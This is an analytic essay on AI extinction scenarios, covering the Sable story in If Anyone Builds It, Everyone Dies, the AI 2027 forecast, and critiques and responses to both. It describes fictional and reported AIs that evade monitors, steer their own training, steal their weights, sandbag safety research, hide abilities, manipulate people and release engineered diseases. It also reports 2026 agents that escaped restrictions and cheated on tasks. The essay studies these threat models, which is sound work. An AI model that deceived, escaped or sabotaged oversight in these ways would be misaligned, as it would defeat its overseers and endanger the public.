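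Nanotechnology is also more central to the 2022 list than one would expect of an illustration. Yudkowsky argues that engineers must get an AI's goals right on the "first critical try", because a misaligned system above a dangerous level of ability would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. He gives five ways a system might reach that level. Two involve building nanotechnology, and in a third the AI improves itself until it can either build nanotechnology or manipulate people at will. In the other two, which need no new physics, the AI can already manipulate people at will, or it builds something smarter than itself on computers it has broken into.

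Without nanotechnology, an AI could still deceive people, copy itself and design its successors, but it would need people to keep the power stations and chip factories running until robots could take over. That might take years, during which the AI could make mistakes and people could notice them. The claim that everyone would die in the same second, without warning, therefore depends heavily on nanotechnology or something equally powerful. The broader claim that humanity would eventually lose to a misaligned superintelligence does not, though it needs other support. The difference matters for policy because inspections, limits on robots and international agreements could all do some good in a struggle that lasted years.

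### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with the general argument, then tells a story titled "One Extinction Scenario", and ends with a proposal for an international treaty to stop AI development. In the story, a company called Galvanic has trained a new AI, Sable, which has a long-term memory and does most of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. Sable also performs better the more computer chips it runs on, because it can think with all of them as a single mind. As a test, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and asks it to solve hard mathematical problems.

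To convey how much thinking this is, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable with a person. Sable produces a hundred strings of numbers per second on each chip, or more than a trillion across all its chips over the sixteen hours. If each string was worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to match it.

Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, using several methods that worked on earlier models, and in Alexander's summary a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. But Sable develops new ways of thinking that these methods do not detect. It concludes that it should escape and become more capable, and it influences its own further training so that later versions will want the same. After Galvanic releases a weaker version to the public, the least closely watched copies begin to work together. Some steal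 Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model on rented computers outside the company's control.

Sable then gathers money, computing power and human helpers, including people who believe it is their AI boyfriend. It acquires laboratories and robot factories, hampers rival companies and makes sure that Galvanic keeps building more Sables. It does not make itself as intelligent as it could, because it cannot yet be sure that its successor would share its goals. It also still needs people to maintain the data centres, so rather than kill everyone with a disease, it releases one that at first looks like a mild cold and later causes cancer. Governments give Sable enormous computing resources to search for cures, and businesses hand AI the work of people who have fallen ill. Because the disease keeps changing, society has to keep extending its use of AI. Eventually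 Sable works out how to control its successors, becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people. It either kills them directly or expands its industry until the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers that the story is only an example and that nobody can know how events would really go. Still, it explains how AI could cause extinction more carefully than Yudkowsky did in 2022. The explanation no longer depends on nanotechnology, because Sable can reach the last stage with either robots or molecular machines, whichever comes first. titotal's objection therefore would not rule out this scenario. Sable also completes all four steps that Vermeer's team at RAND considered necessary for extinction, including the hardest, which is to keep going without human support. However, the story requires a much longer chain of events than the 2022 version.

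During the mathematical trial, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because the proof would attract too much attention. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge did prove it, and the proof has been checked by computer. A real AI has therefore openly shown the ability that Sable hides. This counts a little against the story, in which an AI that good at mathematics can already plan a takeover in secret. It is weak evidence about concealment in general, because a system that shows one ability may still hide another.

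### A retelling closer to present AI

The book's Sable has abilities that the best models of 2025 lacked. Many of these were changed in a video version by AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety. The producers had 40 minutes to cover the story and the book's main arguments. They explained in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they made their changes mainly to simplify the plot and to make the AI more like existing ones.

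In the video, Sable reasons in words, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. It also retrains itself, whereas the book's Sable subtly influences the training that Galvanic will give it the next day. The producers left out Sable's long-term memory, the Riemann hypothesis and some of the later versions of Sable that help it in the book, and they simplified the book's several waves of disease. They wanted to make the point that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design, though they did not consider the book's choices unrealistic.

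This makes the start of the story easier to believe. But Galvanic could in principle read the plans of an AI that thinks in words, so in this version the company has to overlook or misunderstand them. The book avoids that problem by giving Sable a private language. The retelling is also a rough test of how much the ending depends on the details, since the producers changed eight of them and the AI still won. The test is not very demanding, because storytellers decide what happens and the new path has its own improbable steps.

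80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the video, lists several critiques of the book among the producers' sources. Viewers who follow the links will find people who think the whole argument is mistaken. Films meant to alarm rarely offer this, and *The Day After* had to rely on a studio panel to present opposing views.

### What the reviewers thought of the plot

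Alexander reviewed the book shortly before it came out. He called it impressive but disliked the story, which he considered unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. He had an interest in the matter because he had worked on a competing scenario, *AI 2027*, in which companies and governments gradually hand control to AIs because it makes economic sense.

Alexander objected most to Sable's ability to think with so many chips at once. He expects many competing AIs to improve over years, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single AI to become dangerous too fast for anyone to react. The invented technique behind Sable's ability turns the first kind of world into the second. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think something like it is likely, this is their main disagreement with more moderate people and they should have spent more time defending it. If they do not, he could see no reason to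 include it except to rig the story in their favour. He thought that most of the later twists followed from this choice, and that each gave readers another chance to decide that the story sounded crazy.

Alexander suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from about 2005, who said nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. To answer them, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had needed ingenious ways for an AI to get round such precautions. By 2025 companies were connecting AI to everything they could, and Alexander thought the only reasonable reply to the objection was "lol". Much of Sable's ingenuity is therefore unnecessary, and it may also mislead readers. Someone who remembers the story as one of break-ins and an engineered disease could easily conclude that better computer security and disease control would solve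 the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this conclusion. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the book's website, mentions two defences that might have hindered Sable. Governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check that they are not producing anything known to be dangerous, and a great effort to secure the internet could leave an AI fewer places to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares think such measures would make the world "a little more secure", and that extra time is worth having only if humanity uses it to change course. This is a sensible description of a narrow fix because it acknowledges the benefit without treating it as safety. But it appears on a supplementary page that most people who hear the story will never see.

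Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025), complained more about the argument's age. She said that people on mailing lists and blogs had worked out its main points by about 2008, and that roughly the first two-thirds of the book, including the story of Sable, repeated them although much had happened in AI since. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares. It agreed that details matter and welcomed arguments about everything from the growth of AI systems to the speed of neurons, but found the review disappointing and preferred Alexander's, which had disputed particular points without losing sight of the main one.

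A more basic doubt concerns what a story can prove. One of the questions in Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in killing everyone. Sable's victory cannot answer this, since Yudkowsky and Soares decided in advance that it would win. A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent and which steps would have to succeed for the AI to win. Specialists then have to judge how likely each step is. Alexander noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their effort in the book into explaining why an AI would have the wrong goals, and wondered whether that was the step most people doubt.

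### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The harshest attack came in November 2025 from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had reason to answer the book, since they mention in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares used parables in place of evidence. In the chapter on why an AI would develop the wrong goals, they counted about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, another invented AI, but found effectively no research on real systems.

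The chapter relies mainly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people enjoy ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an AI model to improve its results. They think nobody can predict what an AI trained this way will want once it has more power. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution differs in a crucial way, because it can change only an animal's genes, which don't contain what the animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every part of the network directly. They thought gradient descent was closer to how a brain learns. A child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably come to condemn it too.

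This considerably weakens the comparison with evolution, but it does not show that training gives AIs the intended goals, because children also inherit human instincts that no AI shares, and some children rebel.

The charge of unfalsifiability concerns how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the behaviour of present AIs. Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives, since companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because people have long experience of co-workers and nobody has trained them by rewarding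 the appearance of kindness. But Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks, as support for their view. The critics seem right on this point, because if bad behaviour confirms a theory and good behaviour is only noise, it is hard to see what could refute it. Barnett and colleagues added that the bad behaviour looked human rather than alien, since people blackmail and cheat as well.

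The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but need them to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but cannot take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and correct them. They say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

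In a passage that appears in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty does not depend on speed. An AI that engineers can safely test sees no realistic chance to kill everyone, while the one that matters does, so good behaviour by the first may not carry over to the second. They compare this with space probes, which have to work in conditions that cannot be fully reproduced on Earth. Engineers sometimes succeed, but only because they understand their machines far better than anyone understands AI. One critic of the book answered that gradual progress is a strong reason to think humanity might be fine, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had not dealt with it adequately. This critic suspected that the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives humanity more than one attempt. A defender had said that the "it" in the title means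 a misaligned AI already capable of taking over the world. By that definition there is only one attempt, but the definition does not settle how much people might learn from the weaker systems that come first.

The story that Barnett and colleagues dismissed as fiction suggests a way to test this. Galvanic's precautions had all worked on earlier models but fail on Sable, because Sable thinks in a new way. Researchers can check whether this happens in reality by applying the safety methods developed for one generation of AI to the next. The case for gradual correction becomes stronger if the methods usually keep working, whereas if they fail on each new generation in ways its makers did not expect, Yudkowsky and Soares look more credible well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The result would not be conclusive, because even after a long run of successes the methods might fail on the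 first AI able to defeat humanity.

### The authors look back after a year

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien reviewed how the book had aged in its first year. They noted that it had been an instant bestseller, praised by people as different as the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress in January.

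Their review began with the year's events. By March, they wrote, Anthropic had developed a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state, and in April the company announced a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. In May, AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions and soon reached the internet. By July they had broken into other companies, and agents in a similar incident at Anthropic had manipulated people. OpenAI gave its first, partial account only at the end of July, and investigators reported in August that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues also cited Dwarkesh Patel's description of a succession of AI "civilizations" over the summer, in which large groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

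Parts of this resemble the middle of Sable's story, including the escape, the hunt for resources, the cooperation among copies and the use of people. But the agents operated in crowds that chose leaders and argued with one another, while Sable is a single mind with a plan. People also caught the agents and shut down several of the groups. Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite that as the middle stage they had described, in which AIs cause trouble and engineers correct it. But they had also written that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting, and offered this as direct evidence against the book. That evidence was weaker by September 2026, even though nobody had reported a plot to kill everyone.

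The year's events matched the story's intermediate steps better than the inventions Alexander disliked. The agents got out without a new scaling technique, much as the video's producers had supposed an AI might. None of this tests the last third of the plot, in which Sable engineers a disease, takes over the economy and learns to live without people. Yudkowsky and colleagues marked the anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies of the book.

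## AI 2027: a dated scenario and the defences proposed against its ending

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) five months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The scenario follows the development of AI almost month by month and gives figures for much of what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story of Sable as an illustration, but the AI Futures Project called its scenario a best guess and said it was aiming for predictive accuracy, so critics were more justified in faulting its details.

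### How the forecasters built the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, used to work at OpenAI. In a rougher scenario written in August 2021, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. For the new one he worked with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the safety researcher Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before Alexander turned them into a narrative.

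They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it all again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Supporting papers covered computing power, when key abilities would arrive, how fast progress would be after that, what goals AIs might acquire, and security.

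The dates in the later part depend heavily on the group's "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 10 means that a company using AI improves its algorithms ten times as fast as people could alone. To date each milestone, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. In the story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. A step that would take people five years takes about five weeks at a multiplier of 50 but six months at a multiplier of 10, so a modest error in the multiplier moves the dates a long way. The authors thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described.

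AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and rewarded honesty only where someone could check. OpenBrain's older model finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to do that work badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must decide what to do, with DeepCent only two months behind.

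The story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain holds back long enough to build an AI whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AIs win the trust of political leaders, and a system named Consensus-1 ends up running the world. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It kills most of them with an engineered disease and hunts down the survivors with drones. The team wrote this ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the other to show how things might go better. AI 2027 recommends neither as a plan.

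AI 2027 admitted that nobody could really predict such events, and compared the task to predicting a third world war. But armed forces still play out an invasion of Taiwan in advance, and the team thought their own exercise had similar benefits. Filling in the whole picture showed them questions they had overlooked, and public predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. When the story reached AIs more capable than the best humans, the team could have said only that such a system would find some way to win, as people who rely on the chess argument do, but they thought this would have thrown away much of the project's value. They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios.

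### Buterin's defence against disease

The most careful attempt to answer the race ending is *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin questions whether a superintelligence would win, not whether it would be dangerous by default. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but does not argue about the date. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Even the pessimistic version includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin finds it hard to believe that people with such medicine would have no better protection against an epidemic in 2030.

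Buterin proposes to defend against disease with cleaner indoor air (through filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light), sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways of strengthening the immune system. As an illustration, he supposes that better air cuts transmission by a factor of 4, early warning by 3 and a stronger immune system by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He gives a range of perhaps 10 to 20. An epidemic dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A person with measles, among the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 people where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to 0.8 and stop the spread, but a 10-fold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would leave it at 1.5, and measles would keep spreading.

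The calculation also assumes that nearly everybody has the equipment. If half of all transmission happened in buildings without the air improvements, the factor of 4 would shrink to 1.6 and the total would fall from 18 to about 7. Buterin accepts that rapid installation would be unrealistic in the present world. But in the scenario, AI covers prairies with factories within months, and he argues that if the strongest AI can do that, the second strongest can put lamps and filters in buildings.

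He accepts that people could still be harmed, and admits that the measures would not stop swarms of tiny drones or certain exotic organisms, though he thinks neither could bring such a sudden and complete victory. He needs only that an attack would probably fail in part, since an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk it. This is a sensible use of deterrence, but it works best against an AI that must act soon. An AI that could wait, as in the last of Alexander's three routes, might hold off until the defences had decayed or until it was running them.

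Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments and conceded part of this. He suspected real events would be much messier than the race ending, which *AI 2027* kept simple partly to save words. He also agreed the right preparations could foil any particular attack, including a biological one. But he did not think preventing a sudden massacre would win the war, because even if France kept its power grid safe from intruders, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

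### Hacking and manipulation

Buterin knew that filters and sensors would be useless if Consensus-1 could switch them off, so he added three conditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that are not all controlled by Consensus-1, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thought the first condition might or might not be met, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He spent more time on the other two because pessimists tend to treat them as hopeless.

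He expects defenders against hacking to have the advantage in the end. An attacker with exclusive use of a superintelligent bug finder would do great damage for a while. But once software developers have similar tools, they can find the bugs before they release a program, or have an AI prove that the important parts contain none. Some bugs would remain, because human intentions are complicated and because companies use much of any gain in efficiency to write more code. He argues that neither reason applies to the small amount of software that keeps people alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed cannot write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

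His evidence is weaker than his argument. He extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI research tool compiled for him, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. The challenge holds only if some of those copies work for the defenders. An AI that intends to attack has good reason to write code with a flaw only it knows about. One commenter thought that even mathematically checkable tools would be unsafe if a hostile superintelligence supplied them, because it could exploit errors in the checker or in people's understanding of what the tools did.

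Buterin wants to resist manipulation with a more fragmented internet, where no one system can shape what everybody hears, and with AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. An assistant only slightly less capable than a superhuman persuader would help a person analyse what the persuader said. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early, limited example. Equipping the whole population in time would be hard, so he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most.

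Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent might have a system good enough to check OpenBrain's, but that system is misaligned too, and American leaders would be foolish to trust it. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, raised a more practical doubt about the expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead. Chatbots had already drawn some people into delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. His example shows that companies can release a hazard before anyone has built the defence, even when the defence would use much the same technology, though it does not show that the defence could never catch up.

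### One assumption behind three defences

Taken separately, Buterin's proposals look like narrow fixes, because they block the particular weapons used in the ending. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied that a superintelligence would choose something else, and another commenter said that the scenario used a disease only because it is easy to imagine. This defence is weaker for *AI 2027* than for Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, because *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy, so it is fair to examine what it predicted.

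But Buterin's three defences rest on a general argument that defence keeps pace with attack as long as the leading AI does not get far ahead of everyone else. Keeping pace would help against routes nobody has thought of as well as those in the story. Demski's more serious objection was to this argument. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they would supply the filters, the secure code and the analysers. If any of these threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version.

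The defences are therefore likely to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have a 30% chance of having a capable AI they can trust, and that each of the three defences holds 90% of the time if they do and never if they don't. If people need all three, their chance of being protected is 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%. Perfecting every defence would raise this only to 30%, while doubling the chance of having such an AI would raise it to 44%.

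Much of the discussion under Kokotajlo's post was about how to improve that chance. The researcher Tom Davidson thought sabotage might be detectable. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the warning meant. He pointed out that outside experts could easily list governance reforms OpenAI ought to make, but that the absence of some of these reforms has never convinced the public that the company is up to something. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that pressure from the government and most of civil society would have a real effect on OpenAI, and that a company's whole staff might have similar leverage over its AIs. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but in his story the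 leadership trusts it.

They also disagreed about how large a lead is safe. Kokotajlo thought that a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose, and he would have felt better with several companies within three months of one another. Davidson thought six months might be fine, since factories and weapons take years to build. If he is right, a world where only one company makes a trustworthy AI has better prospects than *AI 2027* suggests, and merging all the companies into one national project looks more dangerous. But having many AIs does not help if all are misaligned, because they might combine against people and share the proceeds. Davidson hoped that one of them would inform on the others in return for a reward, which humans could promise more credibly than the other AIs could because humans have courts and contracts. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that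 they could tell which AI to believe.

Kokotajlo asked both Buterin and Davidson to write a few pages of their own, starting where events in *AI 2027* go wrong and showing who builds the defences, when, and why the misaligned AIs fail to stop them. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems with the timing. The request was fair, because a list of defences can omit who pays for them and in what order they arrive more easily than a story can. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project recommended the same kind of test in a post calling for concrete scenarios to stress-test AI policies.

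Buterin still sees a danger and favours slowing down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also supports alignment research and more transparency from companies. He disagrees with many safety researchers mainly about the concentration of AI power. He argues that if a large lead makes defence hopeless, restricting openly available models or racing to beat China could make matters worse. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models and about the danger of relying on a single dominant AI, but disagreed with his wish to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo wrote that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armour, and he thought the most powerful AIs would have to be trustworthy whatever else people did.

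### Readers and dates

More than a million people read *AI 2027* within weeks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing an AI arms race with China. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI forecasts, dismissed it as a work of fiction. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management.

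*AI 2027* was already out of date in one respect when it appeared. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought the event was equally likely to come before or after, had moved to 2028 while the group was writing. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The group kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year. That is reasonable for a story, which needs a specific date, but hardly anyone who sees a year in a title takes it to mean only the most likely single year.

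The estimates have since moved in both directions. The table uses two milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for the company's researchers.

| Date of estimate | What the authors estimated |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for the main events, with later medians |
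| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| February 2026 | Progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace; automated coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

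The 65% figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened. A critic emphasised the slow pace. One of the graders replied on the blog Second Thoughts that the lowest score mostly reflected a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping programmers to begin with, and that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought their dates forward because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. By *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), their medians for the same milestone were more than two years apart, and Lifland still gave it a 10% chance of coming after 2070.

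The latest change followed a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. The scenario's date therefore looks much more plausible than it did in January 2026, though the group now looks rather less able to judge how uncertain its forecasts are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No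 Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year instead of treating it as a possibility.

### What people made of a later date

Journalists paid more attention to the delay than to the forecast behind it. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran its version of a Guardian story from January 2026 under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (the end is coming later, AI will not destroy the world soon). The revision concerned when AI could program by itself. The new forecast put superintelligence at around 2034 and gave no date for human extinction. Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert quoted in the article, argued that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society, which is a better reason for doubt.

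People have some reason to feel relieved when the forecast date moves later. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three because people would have longer to prepare, and Kokotajlo agreed that extra time leaves more room for defences. But a delay does not show that an AI would be loyal, or that it would lose if it turned against people. Anyone who stopped worrying altogether in January had a false sense of security, and by November the forecast had moved most of the way back.

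Kokotajlo and his co-authors share some of the blame. One sympathetic reader predicted a backlash if 2027 passed quietly, and wished they had stated their uncertainty more prominently than in a footnote. In November 2025 they added a clarification near the top of the scenario. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said he regretted not advertising the uncertainty more often. Somebody reminded him that he had named the scenario "AI 2027", and he admitted that a colleague had urged him to call it "AI 2028".

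Disputes over the ending are similar. A commenter observed that arguments about how an AI would attack often reflect an underlying disagreement about how much smarter than people it could become. If so, neither showing that the scenario's disease attack would fail nor making it more plausible would change many minds.

### From prediction to plan

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It is explicitly a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group kept the step-by-step method because gaps can go unnoticed in a plan as easily as in a prediction. Making a recommendation also avoids the problem of the missed date, because events that depart from it do not prove it false, though they can make it look impractical.

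One reader liked the plan's detail but thought it made the politics too easy. It seemed to assume that by 2028 American leaders would see AI much as safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence in which everything depends on relations with China. The reader also wondered why the government never simply takes over the AI companies, since it has the legal power and the companies are unpopular. A general call for international cooperation is hard to criticise in this way. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wanted something sooner and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

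### Giving attackers ideas

Publishing a scenario can also do harm, even if it is accurate and everyone understands it, because it might give somebody a plan. In an online discussion of why so few detailed scenarios exist, one participant claimed to have kept several plausible ones private for this reason. Another replied that governments and large technology companies had surely thought of them already, and that nearly everyone else who read them would lack the power to carry them out. On this view, keeping scenarios secret mostly deprives the public of a warning.

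The reply is convincing about plots that need an army of robots, but less so about disease, where a small group might need only knowledge and some equipment, and AI could supply more of the knowledge. In *AI 2027* itself, outside testers find that a cheap version of one of OpenBrain's models could help amateurs make a biological weapon. *AI 2027* describes this danger without giving usable instructions, and the omission doesn't weaken the story. But sceptics such as Kaveh ask for the practical details that would be most useful to an attacker, so a careful writer has to leave some of their questions unanswered in public and will sometimes look evasive.

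### Stories that help to bring themselves about

A scenario about a race might also encourage one. In *AI 2027* the Chinese company is never far behind, it steals an American model, and American officials reject a slowdown because they fear losing. The race ending was meant as a warning, but a reader who already regards China as the main threat could take it as a reason to build faster and guard the laboratories better. Vance's apparent reference to the scenario fits this worry, since it came in a conversation about the arms race. But American politicians talked about competing with China long before April 2025, and one interview is very weak evidence that the story changed anything. Even the happy ending relies on one dominant American AI that turns out to be trustworthy, and Buterin feared that readers might come to regard that as the only way to survive.

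The other possibility is that AIs learn from the stories. Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of text, which teaches them to imitate many kinds of author and character. Companies then train them to play a helpful assistant. If most of what a model has read about AI assistants concerns treacherous ones, that may affect how it plays the part. *AI 2027* mentions that science fiction tropes seem to appear in the behaviour of real AIs. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, was apparently not very worried about this, judging by the title of its July 2025 post, "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy".

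In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a direct test of the effect in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude cheats to get better scores but contained no examples of cheating. Models trained on documents saying that Claude cheats became more likely to cheat, although further standard training removed the most serious behaviour.

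A year later, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made the models do worse on alignment tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

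These experiments give the worry some basis, but they do not show that a story like *AI 2027* is dangerous. The models were small by present standards, and the researchers trained them on many documents written for the purpose, whereas one scenario is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. All the stories, reviews and arguments about AI takeover together might matter more. The second experiment also suggests that companies can counter the effect by adding accounts of AIs behaving well, which does not require anyone to stop writing. Removing accounts of AIs behaving badly may be less reliable. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain deletes every mention of its trap tests from the training data, but the AIs guess that the traps exist anyway.

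## September 2026: the public asks how exactly it would happen

*AI 2027* gave its readers a month-by-month account of how people might lose control of the world. In September 2026 a much larger audience heard a warning of extinction that included no such account, and many asked for one.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said the coming systems would be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources,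 but he did not explain how an AI with these abilities would kill everyone.

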